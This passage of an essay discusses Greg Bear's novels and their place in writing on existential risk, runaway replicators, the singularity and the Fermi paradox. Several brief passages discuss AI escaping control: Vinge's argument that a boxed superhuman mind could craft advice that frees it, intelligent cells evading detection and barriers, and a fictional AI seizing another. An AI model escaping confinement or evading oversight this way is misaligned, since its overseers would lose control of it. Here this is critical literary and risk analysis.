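# Greg Bear's Fiction in Discussion of AI Risk and Existential Risk

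## Greg Bear and the novels that risk writers drew on

Greg Bear (1951–2022) was an American science fiction writer. His novels of the 1980s and 1990s come up in discussions of runaway technology, hostile self-replicating machines and artificial minds, and writers on existential risk have used them as illustrations. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part of the definition is relevant to Bear because he liked endings in which people survive but are not quite human anymore. A novel may be mentioned often without having changed anyone's thinking, and neither its fame nor its influence is evidence that its author was right about the future.

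Bear, a San Diego native, published his first story in 1967 and began writing full time in 1975. He wrote hard science fiction, in which the plot has to follow from real, or at least defensible, science. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Bear, Greg*, it would be hard to overrate how much six novels he published between 1985 and 1990 did for hard science fiction. The biography on his official website, *About Greg Bear*, credits him with more than thirty novels, five Nebula awards and two Hugos. Bear was not a scientist, but in an undated interview with Eugene Thacker, *Tech Flesh 2*, he said that he loved talking with scientists and tried to get the facts right. He added that because he never had to apply for grants, he could explore ideas that might get a working researcher into trouble.

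### Blood Music

Greg Bear published *Blood Music* as a novelette in the magazine *Analog* in June 1983. It won the Hugo and the Nebula, and he expanded it into a novel in 1985. The central figure, Vergil Ulam, works for Genetron, a company in La Jolla, California, that hopes to sell medical biochips combining protein circuits with silicon. For two years he has also secretly run his own project on what he calls autonomous organic computers.

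Accounts differ on what exactly Ulam altered. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says he turns RNA molecules into living computers. Hawley (2019), in *Blood Music by Greg Bear*, has him working on lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, while Kirkus Reviews' *Blood Music* (1985) describes him using the cell's own DNA. The novel's opening chapters, which BingeBooks' *Blood Music* reprints, settle the question. Ulam rewrites DNA, first in the bacterium *E. coli* and then in lymphocytes. By his own account he works only in introns, stretches of DNA that do not code for protein, and adds new material there. When a cell copies the altered DNA into RNA and builds proteins from it, other cells can read those proteins as messages. A cell might also release the RNA itself, or a piece of DNA, as a message. The cells learn by adding further segments to their DNA. By the time his employer finds out,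 each bacterium has the potential intelligence of a mouse, and the colonies in his dishes look like aerial maps of cities.

His boss objects with some reason, since nobody authorised the work and the labs lack the safeguards for it. Ulam gets two hours to destroy every altered organism. He burns the bacteria but cannot bring himself to burn the lymphocytes, so he injects them into his own blood. He plans to recover them once he has another laboratory, but he does not find one in time.

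At first the cells improve him, for example by sharpening his eyesight. Then, in Hawley's account, they spread their abilities to his other cells and begin to speak inside his head. Edward Milligan, an old school friend, realizes what an epidemic would mean and kills him, but the cells have already spread, because a handshake is enough to pass them on. Michael Bernard, a celebrated scientist with ties to Genetron, discovers that he carries them too, flies to Germany and shuts himself in an isolation laboratory in Wiesbaden. After he leaves, the noocytes (Bear's name for the intelligent cells, from the Greek for mind) absorb nearly all the life of North America, including people, into a single thinking community.

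Readers argue over the ending. Bernard talks with the cells in his body and at last lets them transform him. He enters a world inside himself and finds that nobody there really dies, because the cells keep copying the minds they have taken in. Some people refuse to join, and the cells leave them alone. Meanwhile, a visiting British physicist has helped Bernard reach a theory that enough thought can physically alter the universe, and the trillions of new thinkers provide enough. Eventually the community grows too large for ordinary matter to hold and passes into a realm beyond it.

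Two ideas from the later literature resemble this plot. One is grey goo, a scenario in which self-replicating machines consume the living world. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, named it in 1986, a year after the novel came out, so Bear cannot have been illustrating the phrase. Bear later told Thacker that the story had come to resemble the worst nightmares of nanotechnology's early pioneers. The resemblance is loose, though, because the noocytes, unlike grey goo, have minds and preserve nearly everybody, at least in their own view.

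The other idea is what the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called the technological singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Vinge cited *Blood Music*, which illustrates the idea. Once the cells outthink their hosts, the scientists in Wiesbaden can observe Bernard through the glass but cannot work out what will happen next.

### The Forge of God and Anvil of Stars

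In *The Forge of God* (1987), the danger comes from outside Earth and has very little to do with human cleverness. EBSCO's *The Forge of God/Anvil of Stars by Greg Bear* recounts the plot. One of Jupiter's moons disappears. In Death Valley, a geologist finds a spaceship and, beside it, a dying alien who stowed away to warn others. The alien tells government scientists that the ship is a self-replicating machine that consumed his home planet. In other countries, robots emerge from similar ships with messages of peace.

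The astrophysicist Arthur Gordon recognises what the alien is describing as a von Neumann machine, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. The spacefaring version, a von Neumann probe, is a craft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. Such a probe could be used simply to explore. Bear's version is alarming because it kills and can multiply exponentially. If the number of probes doubles with every round of copying, ten rounds turn one probe into 1,024, so a civilization that launches just one can endanger worlds it will never see. In the novel, someone has done this deliberately to remove competitors before they become a threat.

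An autopsy then shows that the alien was itself a robot. The American government destroys the ship in Death Valley, but this achieves nothing. Gordon comes to believe, correctly, that every visible ship is a decoy, there to study and confuse people while the real weapons land elsewhere. Two bodies of superdense matter, one of them antimatter, are already sinking through the planet and will blow the Earth apart when they meet.

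A second party of aliens, the Benefactors, has been fighting the planet-eaters. They arrive too late to save the Earth, but they recruit human helpers, gather tissue samples and records, and carry a small number of people away. Gordon and his son Marty watch the explosion from one of the rescue ships. The evacuees later settle on Mars, so *The Forge of God* stops just short of human extinction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits the novel with correcting hard science fiction's habit of assuming that the fittest will survive any disaster. The novel's survivors live because the Benefactors rescue them, not because they are fit.

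The story also offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the contrast between the apparent likelihood of alien civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. In Bear's account, the galaxy is quiet because noisy civilizations attract machines that destroy them. Leeper (1987), in a review of *The Forge of God*, called this a neat solution "if not entirely pleasant". He was less impressed by the suggestion, already circulating, that such up-to-date concepts made the novel realistic. He found it somewhat pompous to think that people in the 1980s knew how advanced aliens would attack when people in the 1960s had not, and he called the book only a better guess than many.

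*Anvil of Stars* (1992) takes up the story eight years later. Marty Gordon leads eighty-five other teenagers on a Benefactor warship in search of whoever built the machines. Benefactor law requires that any civilization sending out self-replicating destroyers be destroyed, and leaves the victims to carry this out. The crew first attacks a solar system called Wormwood, which turns out to be a trap. Marty gives up command to Hans, a harder young man, who finds a second suspect, Leviathan. Its inhabitants are likable, protest their innocence and ask for peace. Hans attacks while Marty is visiting them, and the ship destroys their planets. The crew doesn't find proof that they had come to the right place until afterwards, when they discover thousands of young planet-eaters in the system. They also learn that the people they killed knew nothing about the planet-eaters and had been designed by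 the real makers as living decoys.

Early readers noticed that this makes the mission's morality peculiar. Zweig (1992), in a post on *Anvil of Stars*, cited the novel's passing remark that sending out killer probes tends to be a phase civilizations outgrow. Ships slower than light take so long to arrive that the avengers will usually find the descendants of the guilty, who may have become harmless. Zweig added that the Benefactors, in launching a shipload of armed humans, are themselves sending out self-replicating destroyers of worlds. Leviathan happened to be still making its weapons, but Bear leaves open whether this lucky discovery turns a bad decision into a good one.

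### Queen of Angels and Slant

In *Queen of Angels* (1990), Bear turned to minds that people build deliberately. The novel is set in 2047, when most Americans in good jobs have undergone "therapy", in which microscopic machines repair the personality. A famous poet murders eight of his followers, and three of the four plots follow the people trying to understand why.

The fourth concerns two artificial intelligences. AXIS is the mind of a space probe that has reached Alpha Centauri. Jill is a more powerful system on Earth whose tasks include interpreting what AXIS sends back. Jill is the larger program and contains a full simulation of AXIS, as Wexelblat (1992) notes in *Queen of Angels*, though readers often describe the two as twins. The blogger stoutfellow (2007), in *Queen of Angels*, finds it odd that Jill far exceeds any human in intelligence but is not yet self-aware, knows that she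 is not, and finds the notion puzzling.

The probe AXIS finds life on a planet of Alpha Centauri B but not the company it was looking for. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Queen of Angels*, it then becomes self-aware in its loneliness and despair. Jill also becomes self-aware. Randy Stafford, in a reader's review on LibraryCat's *Queen of Angels*, attributes both awakenings to grief and a sense of betrayal, because a mind must be able to feel wronged before it has a self that can be wronged. He was unsure whether indignation produces the self or the reverse, and he doubted that Bear had decided. The people on Earth who follow the probe's reports over the network mostly miss these awakenings. They chase false leads and end in despair although, as stoutfellow observes, what they hoped for has appeared elsewhere.

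These scenes reflect a theory of mind close to the one that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, popularised in *The Society of Mind*. In this view, a mind is made up of many semi-independent agents, most of them unconscious, and the self is an agent that develops late and manages the others. On this theory, a system could be enormously capable and still lack a self, as Jill does at first.

*Slant* (1997), whose title Bear also wrote as just a slash, returns to the same world a few years later. Therapy is failing across the country. Jill has recently recovered from a breakdown when she receives a message from an artificial intelligence she does not know and did not help design. The *Slant* page on Bear's website presents this as her first meeting with a stranger of her own kind.

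The stranger is Roddy. Kirkus Reviews' *Slant* describes him as a distributed neural network made of bacteria, created by a brilliant and unbalanced scientist named Seefa Schnee. He runs Omphalos, a fortress in Idaho that passes for a repository of frozen bodies. Its owners, a secret society of the very rich, plan to stay inside while the society outside collapses. To hasten the collapse, Schnee has released an agent that undoes people's therapy. Jill is wary of Roddy, then fascinated, and tries to teach him some morality. He attacks her and takes her over, and she has to fight for her life while a robber and federal investigators close in on the building.

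Shalizi, in *De nos fabula* (1999), thought Bear too tough-minded to tell the old story of a creature turning on its maker: in the world of *Slant*, people may tamper with whatever they like, and there will be consequences, but no power stands ready to punish them for trying. Roddy fits this description, since he is dangerous largely because of who built him and what they wanted. Agapow (1998), in a review of *Slant*, noted the more mundane detail that computers in the novel have permanently put a large part of the population out of work.

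### What readers dispute

Readers who agree on what happens in *Blood Music* disagree about how to judge it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the spread of the noocytes an "ultimately benign" pandemic, while the introduction to a radio reading, The World's *Blood Music* (2015), calls them a killer virus that has wiped out most of North America. The disagreement depends on whether the people inside the cells are still the same people as before, and on how much it matters that the cells respected a refusal when most of their hosts had no chance to give one. A reader who thinks they are the same people can find the book hopeful, but otherwise the noocytes have killed most of a continent's population.

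*The Forge of God* raises the question of why the real galaxy seems silent. The galaxy might be empty, or life might be too far apart to notice, and in neither case would the silence be a threat. Bear imagined that the galaxy is silent because civilizations have been massacred. His idea resembles the dark forest hypothesis, named after Liu Cixin's 2008 novel, that civilizations keep quiet for fear of being destroyed. If either idea is close to the truth, drawing attention to ourselves could be fatal.

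The obituaries of 2022 gave people a reason to consider whether Bear had foreseen modern AI with Jill, the artificial intelligence in *Queen of Angels*. In a review of the novel, Cook (1994) thought that Bear never gave the impression of making specific predictions about the near future, and counted this among the book's strengths. The answer depends largely on what counts as a successful prediction, since many writers expected machines to rival human thought someday, but far fewer proposed that a machine would become conscious because it was lonely.

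## Blood Music as a warning or as a hopeful transformation

### What Vinge cited Bear for

Vinge (1993) linked *Blood Music* to the singularity in a single parenthetical sentence of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in Ohio that March. Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterward.

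Vinge's argument starts with four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might "wake up", or large networks and their users might do so together. People might become so closely joined to their machines that the pair counts as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain directly. Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement in computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Hardware matters much less to the biological route, which Bear's cells take, so the hardware trend lends little support to Bear's plot.

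Vinge argued that a superhuman mind would speed up progress, including the design of still smarter minds, with each round taking less time than the last. The statistician I. J. Good had described this process in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. Vinge compared it to the rise of humans. Natural selection tests adaptations through the survival or death of animals, while people can test them in imagination, thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests much faster again would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals. Developments expected in a million years, if ever, might arrive within a century. Vinge added that Bear "paints a picture of the major changes happening in a matter of hours".

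He also argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation gives a company or an army such an advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets it first. Nor did he think that confining the new mind, as Eric Drexler had proposed, would work. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, one hour for them would be about 114 years for it, enough time to come up with helpful advice that would also set it free.

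Vinge cited Bear to illustrate how quickly the change could happen, and again in a short list of works from the 1960s to the 1980s that showed recognition of the coming change spreading. Oddly, he did not mention Bear near the end of the paper, where *Blood Music* would fit best. There he asks what becomes of a person once minds can copy and merge pieces of themselves, which nearly describes life among the noocytes, but the only story he cites is by Larry Niven. He also declined to call such a future good or bad. He thought it resembled both our happiest dreams and his worst case, and was too different from our world for the usual ideas of good and evil to fit.

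The sentence about Bear appears in only some versions of the paper. It is in the symposium proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), and in the copy on Vinge's own site, where the note lists both the 1983 story and the 1985 novel. An edited version hosted at Carnegie Mellon University, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), omits the sentence and goes straight from the million years to the word "singularity". It includes the 1983 story only in a list of other sources at the end, without indicating what Vinge used it for.

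Twelve years later, Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, used the story as an example of a hard takeoff, in which the transition takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious precursors. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people may disagree about when it began. He listed three authors for the soft kind, but only "Blood Music" for the hard kind. He called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing", likened its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, and said it offered lots of fun stories but few that anyone would want to be part of. He still thought it likely, however. In a later essay that Gizmodo excerpted, a research group finally gets an experiment right and the result transforms the world within hours.

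*Blood Music* fits this definition only partly. Ulam works on his secret project for two years, and his employer spots the danger before the cells leave the lab. Only the last stage is abrupt, and it surprises the public because the few people who had warning either told no one or responded badly.

### The case for a warning

Dinello's *Technophobia!* (2005) provides a theoretical basis for reading *Blood Music* as a warning. Dinello argues that science fiction often treats technology as a virus that enters people and societies, takes control, and changes its host to help itself survive, while the people who believe they are in charge merely carry it. Sententia (2007) quotes him as writing that Bear's novel takes the horror of intelligent, self-replicating machines to its extreme, "the termination of the natural world".

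Much in the plot supports him. The company relies on the man who made the cells to destroy them, and he does not, though nobody involved wants to end the world. The reviewer couchtomoon (2016), in *more nerddoomdeification*, blames a "sociopathic nerd" who tests a hunch with little thought for the consequences. Sententia points out that once he is out of the building, even his bath water spreads the cells.

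The ending is supposed to make up for this, since the cells preserve the minds they take. But everyone who reports that the absorbed people are alive and well is either a noocyte or living among them. Dinello's chapter has a good deal about parasites that alter their hosts' behavior to spread, including the mind-controlling slugs of Robert Heinlein's 1951 novel *The Puppet Masters*. If the noocytes work like that, a successful infection would produce Michael Bernard's willingness to let them transform him, so his willingness can't count as evidence that the transformation is good. Bear takes the reader inside with Bernard and presents what he finds there as real, so the cells are probably honest within the novel, but people facing such cells in real life would not have that assurance.

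Still, Dinello was arguing against enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expect technology to free us from the body. According to the publisher's summary of Dinello's book, science fiction writers see posthuman evolution as the beginning of the end of human freedom, values and identity. A book with that thesis was likely to treat *Blood Music* as horror. "Termination" is also a strong word for a process that leaves alone the people who refuse it.

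Grey goo is the other source of the warning reading. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Grey Goo* places the novel among the scenario's precursors, along with the 1958 film *The Blob*, in which a thing from space turns people and animals into more of itself. Christianity Today's *Let Us Prey* (2003) describes guidelines for preventing grey goo, drafted by Drexler and colleagues at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. The guidelines called for built-in mechanisms to stop machines from reproducing in the natural environment, ways to detect and shut them down, and strong prohibitions on anything that would let them mutate. Ulam's cells would fail all three requirements, because they thrive outside the lab, he cannot switch them off, and they learn by adding to their own DNA.

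### The case for hope

According to the same encyclopedia entry, the "seeming devastation" in *Blood Music* turns out to have an upside, which agrees with the Encyclopedia's description of the pandemic as ultimately benign. Glenn (2019), in *Diamond Age 75 (6)*, places the novel in a tradition of transhumanist fiction, in which people evolve past their present physical and mental limits. He names Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* as a predecessor. In that novel, too, humanity's children join a larger mind and the adults lose them, and readers have long found it both sad and uplifting.

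Sententia makes the fullest argument for hope, and it is mainly about how people read Blood Music. Readers who sympathize only with humanity will find a horror story, because they never consider the cells as minds with a point of view. Readers who also empathize with the cells can imagine a harmonious global intelligence that has overcome some of humanity's failings, in which selfishness disappears along with the individual self. Sententia argues that imagining so different a consciousness could lead to a more comprehensive ethics, but does not recommend that anyone give up being human.

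Sententia's evidence for this comes from the historian Lynn Hunt, who argued that the novels of the 1740s and 1750s helped create the idea of human rights. Military officers and upper-class men read about servant girls exploited by their masters, identified with the girls, and became more willing to believe that people of every class had the same rights. A novel about intelligent cells might similarly extend a reader's sympathies.

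One weakness of the comparison is that the servant girl had no power, whereas the noocytes in *Blood Music* have nearly all of it. Readers who felt for her were learning to notice a wrong. In the novel, the people the noocytes absorb without asking are the ones who resemble her. Empathy with the noocytes may help a reader understand what they want, but it does not show that they were entitled to take it. It does help the reader see that, if the merged minds really are conscious and content, counting only the lost human bodies leaves out part of the outcome.

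Sententia also says that most commentators on *Blood Music* see a horror story, but quotes only Dinello. Annalee Newitz did not read it that way, and recalls in *Nanophobia*, an August 2003 newspaper column, that the novel made nanotechnology exciting. Newitz took from it the idea that a human body is a collection of parts that usually cooperate, and that only "sloppy, wild evolution" keeps us whole. On this view, clever enough machines might take us apart and build something better.

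The column is mainly about people who feared nanotechnology. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had warned that it could reduce us to grey goo, and Newitz joked that he seemed to have bought into Bear's vision, though the joke isn't evidence that McKibben had read Bear. Newitz thought such critics had mistaken science fiction's moral lessons for its science lessons, and so were neglecting duller and more likely harms. In lab experiments, for example, particles released in making carbon nanotubes had damaged the lungs of rats, which was a good reason to protect factory workers. Newitz enjoyed the transformation as fiction and didn't expect it to happen, whereas Sententia wanted scientists to engage with such stories when they thought about ethics.

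López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, had already given a reason to be wary of that. He closely examined two texts about nanotechnology and found that they used storytelling techniques from science fiction to bridge the gap between what was possible and what they promised. He concluded that this made it harder to analyze the technology's ethical and social effects critically. Sententia defends speculative fiction with the example of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which gave the public a shorthand for government surveillance. The example is fair, but the novel is a warning, so it supports the usefulness of frightening books at least as well as that of hopeful ones.

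### Could it happen in hours?

Both readings assume the change can happen as fast as it does in the novel. A calculation in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) made such speeds seem plausible. He imagined a bottle of chemicals containing a tiny machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Each copy does the same, so the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2^36, or about 69 billion, after ten hours. By Drexler's figures, the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, if they didn't run out of chemicals long before then.

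The same arithmetic applies to cells. A human body has about 30 trillion, and a single cell needs about 45 doublings to reach that number. At Drexler's rate, this would take twelve and a half hours. But lymphocytes, the white blood cells that Ulam alters, take roughly six to twelve hours to divide even when dividing quickly, so 45 doublings would take between eleven and twenty-two days. Bear's cells avoid this limit by converting existing cells instead of growing a whole body's worth from scratch, though each cell still has to receive the new instructions and act on them.

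Distance is also a problem. Doubling continues only while every cell can reach fresh material, and in a large colony only the cells at the edge can. North America is about 4,500 kilometers across, so the cells would have to average 450 kilometers an hour to cover it in ten hours. A sheet of tissue couldn't spread that fast. An infection carried by airline passengers could reach the whole continent in a day, but it would still have to grow in each place it reached.

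In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas published an analysis of how fast self-replicating machines could consume the living world, a process he called ecophagy. The main limit on their speed was the heat they would release as they took apart living matter and built copies of themselves. Freitas assumed they would use about 100 million joules for each kilogram they converted, and calculated that machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some twenty months to finish. Faster machines would run hotter, making them easier to detect.

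A rough calculation shows that this limit is hard to reconcile with a timescale of hours. The dry mass of all life on Earth is about 10^15 kilograms, so converting it would release about 10^23 joules, using Freitas's figure for energy per kilogram. That is between one and two percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs in twenty months, but more than twenty times what it absorbs in ten hours, and heat released that quickly would destroy the machines along with everything else. Noocytes would need much less energy, since they rearrange living tissue instead of rebuilding it molecule by molecule. But even with a hundredth of the energy, converting all life in ten hours would release heat at more than a fifth of the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight.

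Freitas meant his numbers to be useful. According to an article on the website Edge, his paper went to the American officials responsible for President Clinton's nanotechnology initiative, and it explained how to use global warming to measure the machines' spread. The article also describes it as extraordinary that Freitas and the computer scientist Bill Joy were debating a technology so far off that even "infancy" would be a premature word for it.

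Drexler later played the scenario down. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that molecular manufacturing does not require machines that can live and reproduce in the wild. A factory that was fixed in place, ran on special chemicals and could not evolve would do the job better, so an accidental outbreak need never be possible. Someone might still build a free-living replicator on purpose, but nobody has. Urbanomic's *Synthesising Complexity* observes that Drexler's nanobots never appeared and that public attention largely moved on to fields such as artificial intelligence.

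The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford raised a more general objection to runaways, including Vinge's. He argued that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would act like friction and hold the process back. Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see what form the friction took. He said there might be problems nobody had guessed, but some barriers that people regard as immutable might turn out to be misconceptions. His reply is hard to refute, but it gives little reason to expect a runaway to take hours instead of years, because even a cleverer cell would have to obey the real limits on heat and distance.

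### Why intelligent cells differ from grey goo

Those limits offer less protection against an intelligent replicator. A mindless one follows its program, so engineers can work out what it needs and withhold it, and it will keep giving off heat even if the heat leads people to it. Noocytes could notice that they were attracting attention and slow down, or hide inside people who seemed healthy, as they do in Ulam at first. Freitas's plan for early detection would be much less reliable against an opponent that understood it. Vinge's argument about the fast-thinking prisoner also applies, since the cells could try to work out how to get past any barrier that people design.

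On the other hand, the noocytes can negotiate and restrain themselves, which grey goo cannot do. They talk with Bernard and leave alone the people who refuse them. They can show mercy because they have minds, but their minds also make them very hard to stop. Whether *Blood Music* ends well therefore depends on what the cells want, and Ulam made them intelligent without choosing their goals. A reader could be relieved by the ending and still think that nobody should repeat the experiment.

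Waste heat from consuming the biosphere has no bearing on how fast an AI transition would be. The window Vinge gave in 1993 for superhuman intelligence ends in 2030, about four years away as of late 2026, but that date doesn't indicate how long the transition would take once it began. Vinge used "Blood Music" only as an example of a very fast transition, and the story is not a reason to expect one.

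## The Forge of God and the danger of being noticed

The machines in *The Forge of God* come from beyond Earth, unlike the cells in *Blood Music*, which escape from a laboratory. Humanity's only mistake is to make enough noise to attract them. Bear compares humanity to "an infant lost in the woods, crying its heart out", whose cries bring the wolves.

### Bear's answer to the Fermi paradox

The argument behind the image is that self-copying probes can reach every star in the galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed, so a single hostile civilization could put weapons everywhere. Only quiet civilizations would survive, so a young one listening for neighbors would hear nothing.

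The claim about time is the least controversial. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, estimates that colonizing the galaxy would take between one million and a hundred million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the typical Earth-like planet is almost two billion years older, so another civilization could easily have had a long enough head start to do it.

The argument is strong mainly because it requires only one maker. An explanation based on nuclear war would require every civilization to destroy itself independently, because a single exception could fill the galaxy. Ćirković prefers explanations that need few separate causes, a principle he takes from the astronomer and novelist David Brin.

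The physicist Frank Tipler used the same premise of self-copying probes to conclude that there are no other civilizations. As Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains, if even one civilization had sent out such probes, they should have reached every star by now, yet we see none here. Bear avoids Tipler's conclusion by supposing that the probes stay out of sight until they attack.

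### How readers received it

The physicist John Cramer reviewed the novel for the Los Angeles Times in 1987, in *Self-Reproducing Machines From Another Planet*. He thought every novel about alien contact had to convince the reader of an answer to the Fermi paradox, and quoted Bear's answer, "The galactic skies are full of hawks". Cramer admired the book but didn't say how likely he thought that answer was. He was more interested in how little the characters can do. Hard science fiction usually gives its hero a problem to solve, but Bear's characters behave sensibly and it makes no difference. Cramer found the ending rather flat and guessed, correctly, that Bear was preparing a sequel.

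An undated blog post, *Fermi Forge*, treats the novel as a theory about the real universe and calls it one of the most convincing explanations of the Fermi paradox. The blogger reasons that sending machines across the galaxy will become so easy that somebody will inevitably do it, and that the chance of our being alone is astronomically low. By this reasoning, machines from other civilizations should be here already, and the blogger can't think of a likelier reason for their absence than machines that destroy worlds. The weak point is the confidence that other civilizations exist, for which the post gives no evidence.

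The blogger also expects us to stop broadcasting radio soon because our technology will change. If other civilizations do the same, we can explain their radio silence without hawks, and only the missing machines are left to explain.

The astrophysicist Elizabeth Stanway quoted the passage about the infant in "The Dark Forest", a 2023 essay on her University of Warwick blog, where she notes that similar ideas are older than Liu Cixin's novel. She also joked about the subject in an April Fools' paper, which she describes in *Prescience, Prediction, Extrapolation and Inspiration* (2026). For the paper, she searched old pulp magazines to see where writers had placed their aliens. Andromeda, Draco and Cygnus came up most often, but she recommended looking at Lacerta, Equuleus and Scutum if the dark forest hypothesis is true, presumably because any civilizations there would be hiding.

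### Who had the idea first

Other writers had used this answer before Bear. In 1963 Fred Saberhagen began publishing stories about berserkers, automated warships that have outlived their makers and keep trying to destroy all life. The deadly probes hypothesis is also called the berserker hypothesis, after these stories. Ćirković also lists two novels by Gregory Benford, from 1977 and 1983, and Cramer noticed that Bear's solution resembled Benford's.

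Brin introduced the idea to the scientific literature in "The Great Silence", a 1983 review of explanations for the paradox. He wrote that it "need only happen once" to determine the state of the whole galaxy, with other civilizations dying soon after they discovered radio. This is very close to the premise of *The Forge of God*, published four years later. According to Ćirković, Brin found only one other hypothesis that fitted the observations equally well without needing many separate causes. In *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, a 2014 essay for Cato Unbound, Brin reported that people call explanations for the paradox "fermis", and that some are "chillingly plausible".

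Liu's *The Dark Forest* appeared twenty-one years after Bear's novel. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one reader cited *The Forge of God* and its sequel as evidence that the idea was not original to Liu. Bear did use the idea earlier, but this doesn't establish that Liu had read him. An article on Big Think connects Liu's view of the universe with a simulation and with game theory, and he could have arrived at the idea that way without Bear.

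Specialists who list fiction on the subject sometimes leave Bear out. Ćirković names Saberhagen, Benford and Alastair Reynolds as the novelists of deadly probes, and does not mention Bear in his discussion or references. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Fermi Paradox* entry has a category for stories in which the universe is dangerous to anyone who draws attention. It includes Saberhagen, Liu, Stephen Baxter and one of Brin's novels, but not *The Forge of God*, which the encyclopedia praises elsewhere. Liu's phrase has spread beyond astronomy. *Dark Forest Theories*, a post on LessWrong, applies it to any situation in which you can't see something because it does not want you to find it.

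### Deadly probes and the dark forest

If deadly probes are responsible, the galaxy is quiet because most of its civilizations are dead. A single maker of probes could have caused this, and that maker may be long gone. Under the dark forest hypothesis, many civilizations may still be alive, all hiding.

Liu's version also gives everyone a reason to attack. In Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest Hypothesis is absurd*, the economics writer Noah Smith summarizes it as the claim that it is rational to destroy any alien civilization you come across. Liu's characters assume that every civilization wants above all to survive, and that civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter stays the same. They also assume that no civilization can be sure what another intends, and that a weak one might suddenly overtake a strong one in technology, so striking first seems safest.

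*The Forge of God* combines deadly probes with the idea that civilizations keep quiet to survive. One character warns that worlds which don't know enough to keep quiet "get eaten", which implies that others have learned to. Bear's universe is less bleak than Liu's, however, because the Benefactors take risks to rescue strangers and enforce a law against killer probes. If Liu's assumptions held without exception, helping a species that might one day become a rival would be foolish.

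Which hypothesis is true matters for deciding whether to send messages to the stars. Silence would help in a dark forest. Ćirković considers two ways probes might operate, and silence would also help against probes that home in on radio signals, but not against probes that sweep the galaxy automatically. Silence may not be realistic, though. In National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?*, the astronomer Seth Shostak says that nobody has ever thought of turning off all our radars because they might be dangerous, and that a civilization trying to hide may not be sophisticated enough to succeed.

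### Would we have seen the probes?

In 2013, Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that killer machines filling the galaxy would very likely have reached and destroyed us already, even if they replicated slowly. Earth has had life for more than three billion years, so machines that attacked every living planet would have had plenty of time to get here.

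A defender of Bear's idea can reply that the machines act only after detecting radio signals, which we have been broadcasting for only a little over a century. If the nearest probe were fifty light-years away and traveled at a tenth of the speed of light, it would take five hundred years to arrive after detecting our signals, so our survival so far would be very weak evidence against the idea. But this reply requires probes to be scarce, and the reason to expect them at all was that they multiply. If they had spread to every solar system, the one in ours would have detected our first broadcasts within hours.

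There is no sign of a von Neumann probe in our solar system. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, the biologist Axel Kowald (2016) points out that a large asteroid would suit a probe well because it has plenty of material and weak gravity. NASA's Dawn spacecraft visited the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt, Vesta and Ceres, and found nothing artificial. This is only weak evidence that there are no probes, since one could be hidden in many other places in the belt.

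Bear's way of destroying planets is also conspicuous. Blowing the Earth apart would take at least 2 × 10^32 joules, about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a week. Astronomers might see the flash if they happened to be watching the right star, but they probably wouldn't be if such explosions are rare.

### Would copying errors stop them?

Kowald's own explanation is that probes deteriorate over generations. They copy themselves with limited precision, so each copy may be slightly worse than the last. Living cells face the same problem because ribosomes, which make proteins, are themselves partly made of protein. If ribosomes are accurate enough, the error rate stabilizes, but below a certain accuracy, errors build up until protein production collapses.

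Kowald illustrates this with a deliberately simple model. The quality of a probe after n generations is S(n) = q^n, where q is the fraction of quality that survives each copying. The time needed to build the next probe is T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d), where S_d is the quality at which copying fails and k sets the overall speed. Kowald assumes that each copying loses 5 percent of quality (q = 0.95) and that copying fails at 10 percent of the original quality. Building a probe takes 500 years at first and longer as quality falls. The lineage dies out after about 45 generations. If stars are five light-years apart, it gets no farther than 225 light-years from home. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

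The model guarantees this result because any q below 1 eventually leads to failure. Kowald admits that engineers could build probes that avoid this failure, as cells do, but his main argument is that they would have no reason to. Better quality control slows copying, and makers who live at most a few thousand years would prefer quick results from nearby stars to perfect ones from the far side of the galaxy.

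That is a reasonable account of explorers, but it fits Bear's makers less well, because a weapon that fails after 225 light-years would not reach most of their competitors. Kowald's argument also assumes that every civilization makes the same choice, and Bear's scenario requires only one exception. Copying errors could even increase the danger. Ćirković suggests that a random fault, passed on to later copies, might turn a peaceful probe into a deadly one.

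### Does the silence need explaining?

The most damaging objection is that there may be no paradox to explain. In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler (who named grey goo) and the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the paradox comes from treating guesses as if they were known quantities. People estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying several factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. They usually use a single best guess for each, although some are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

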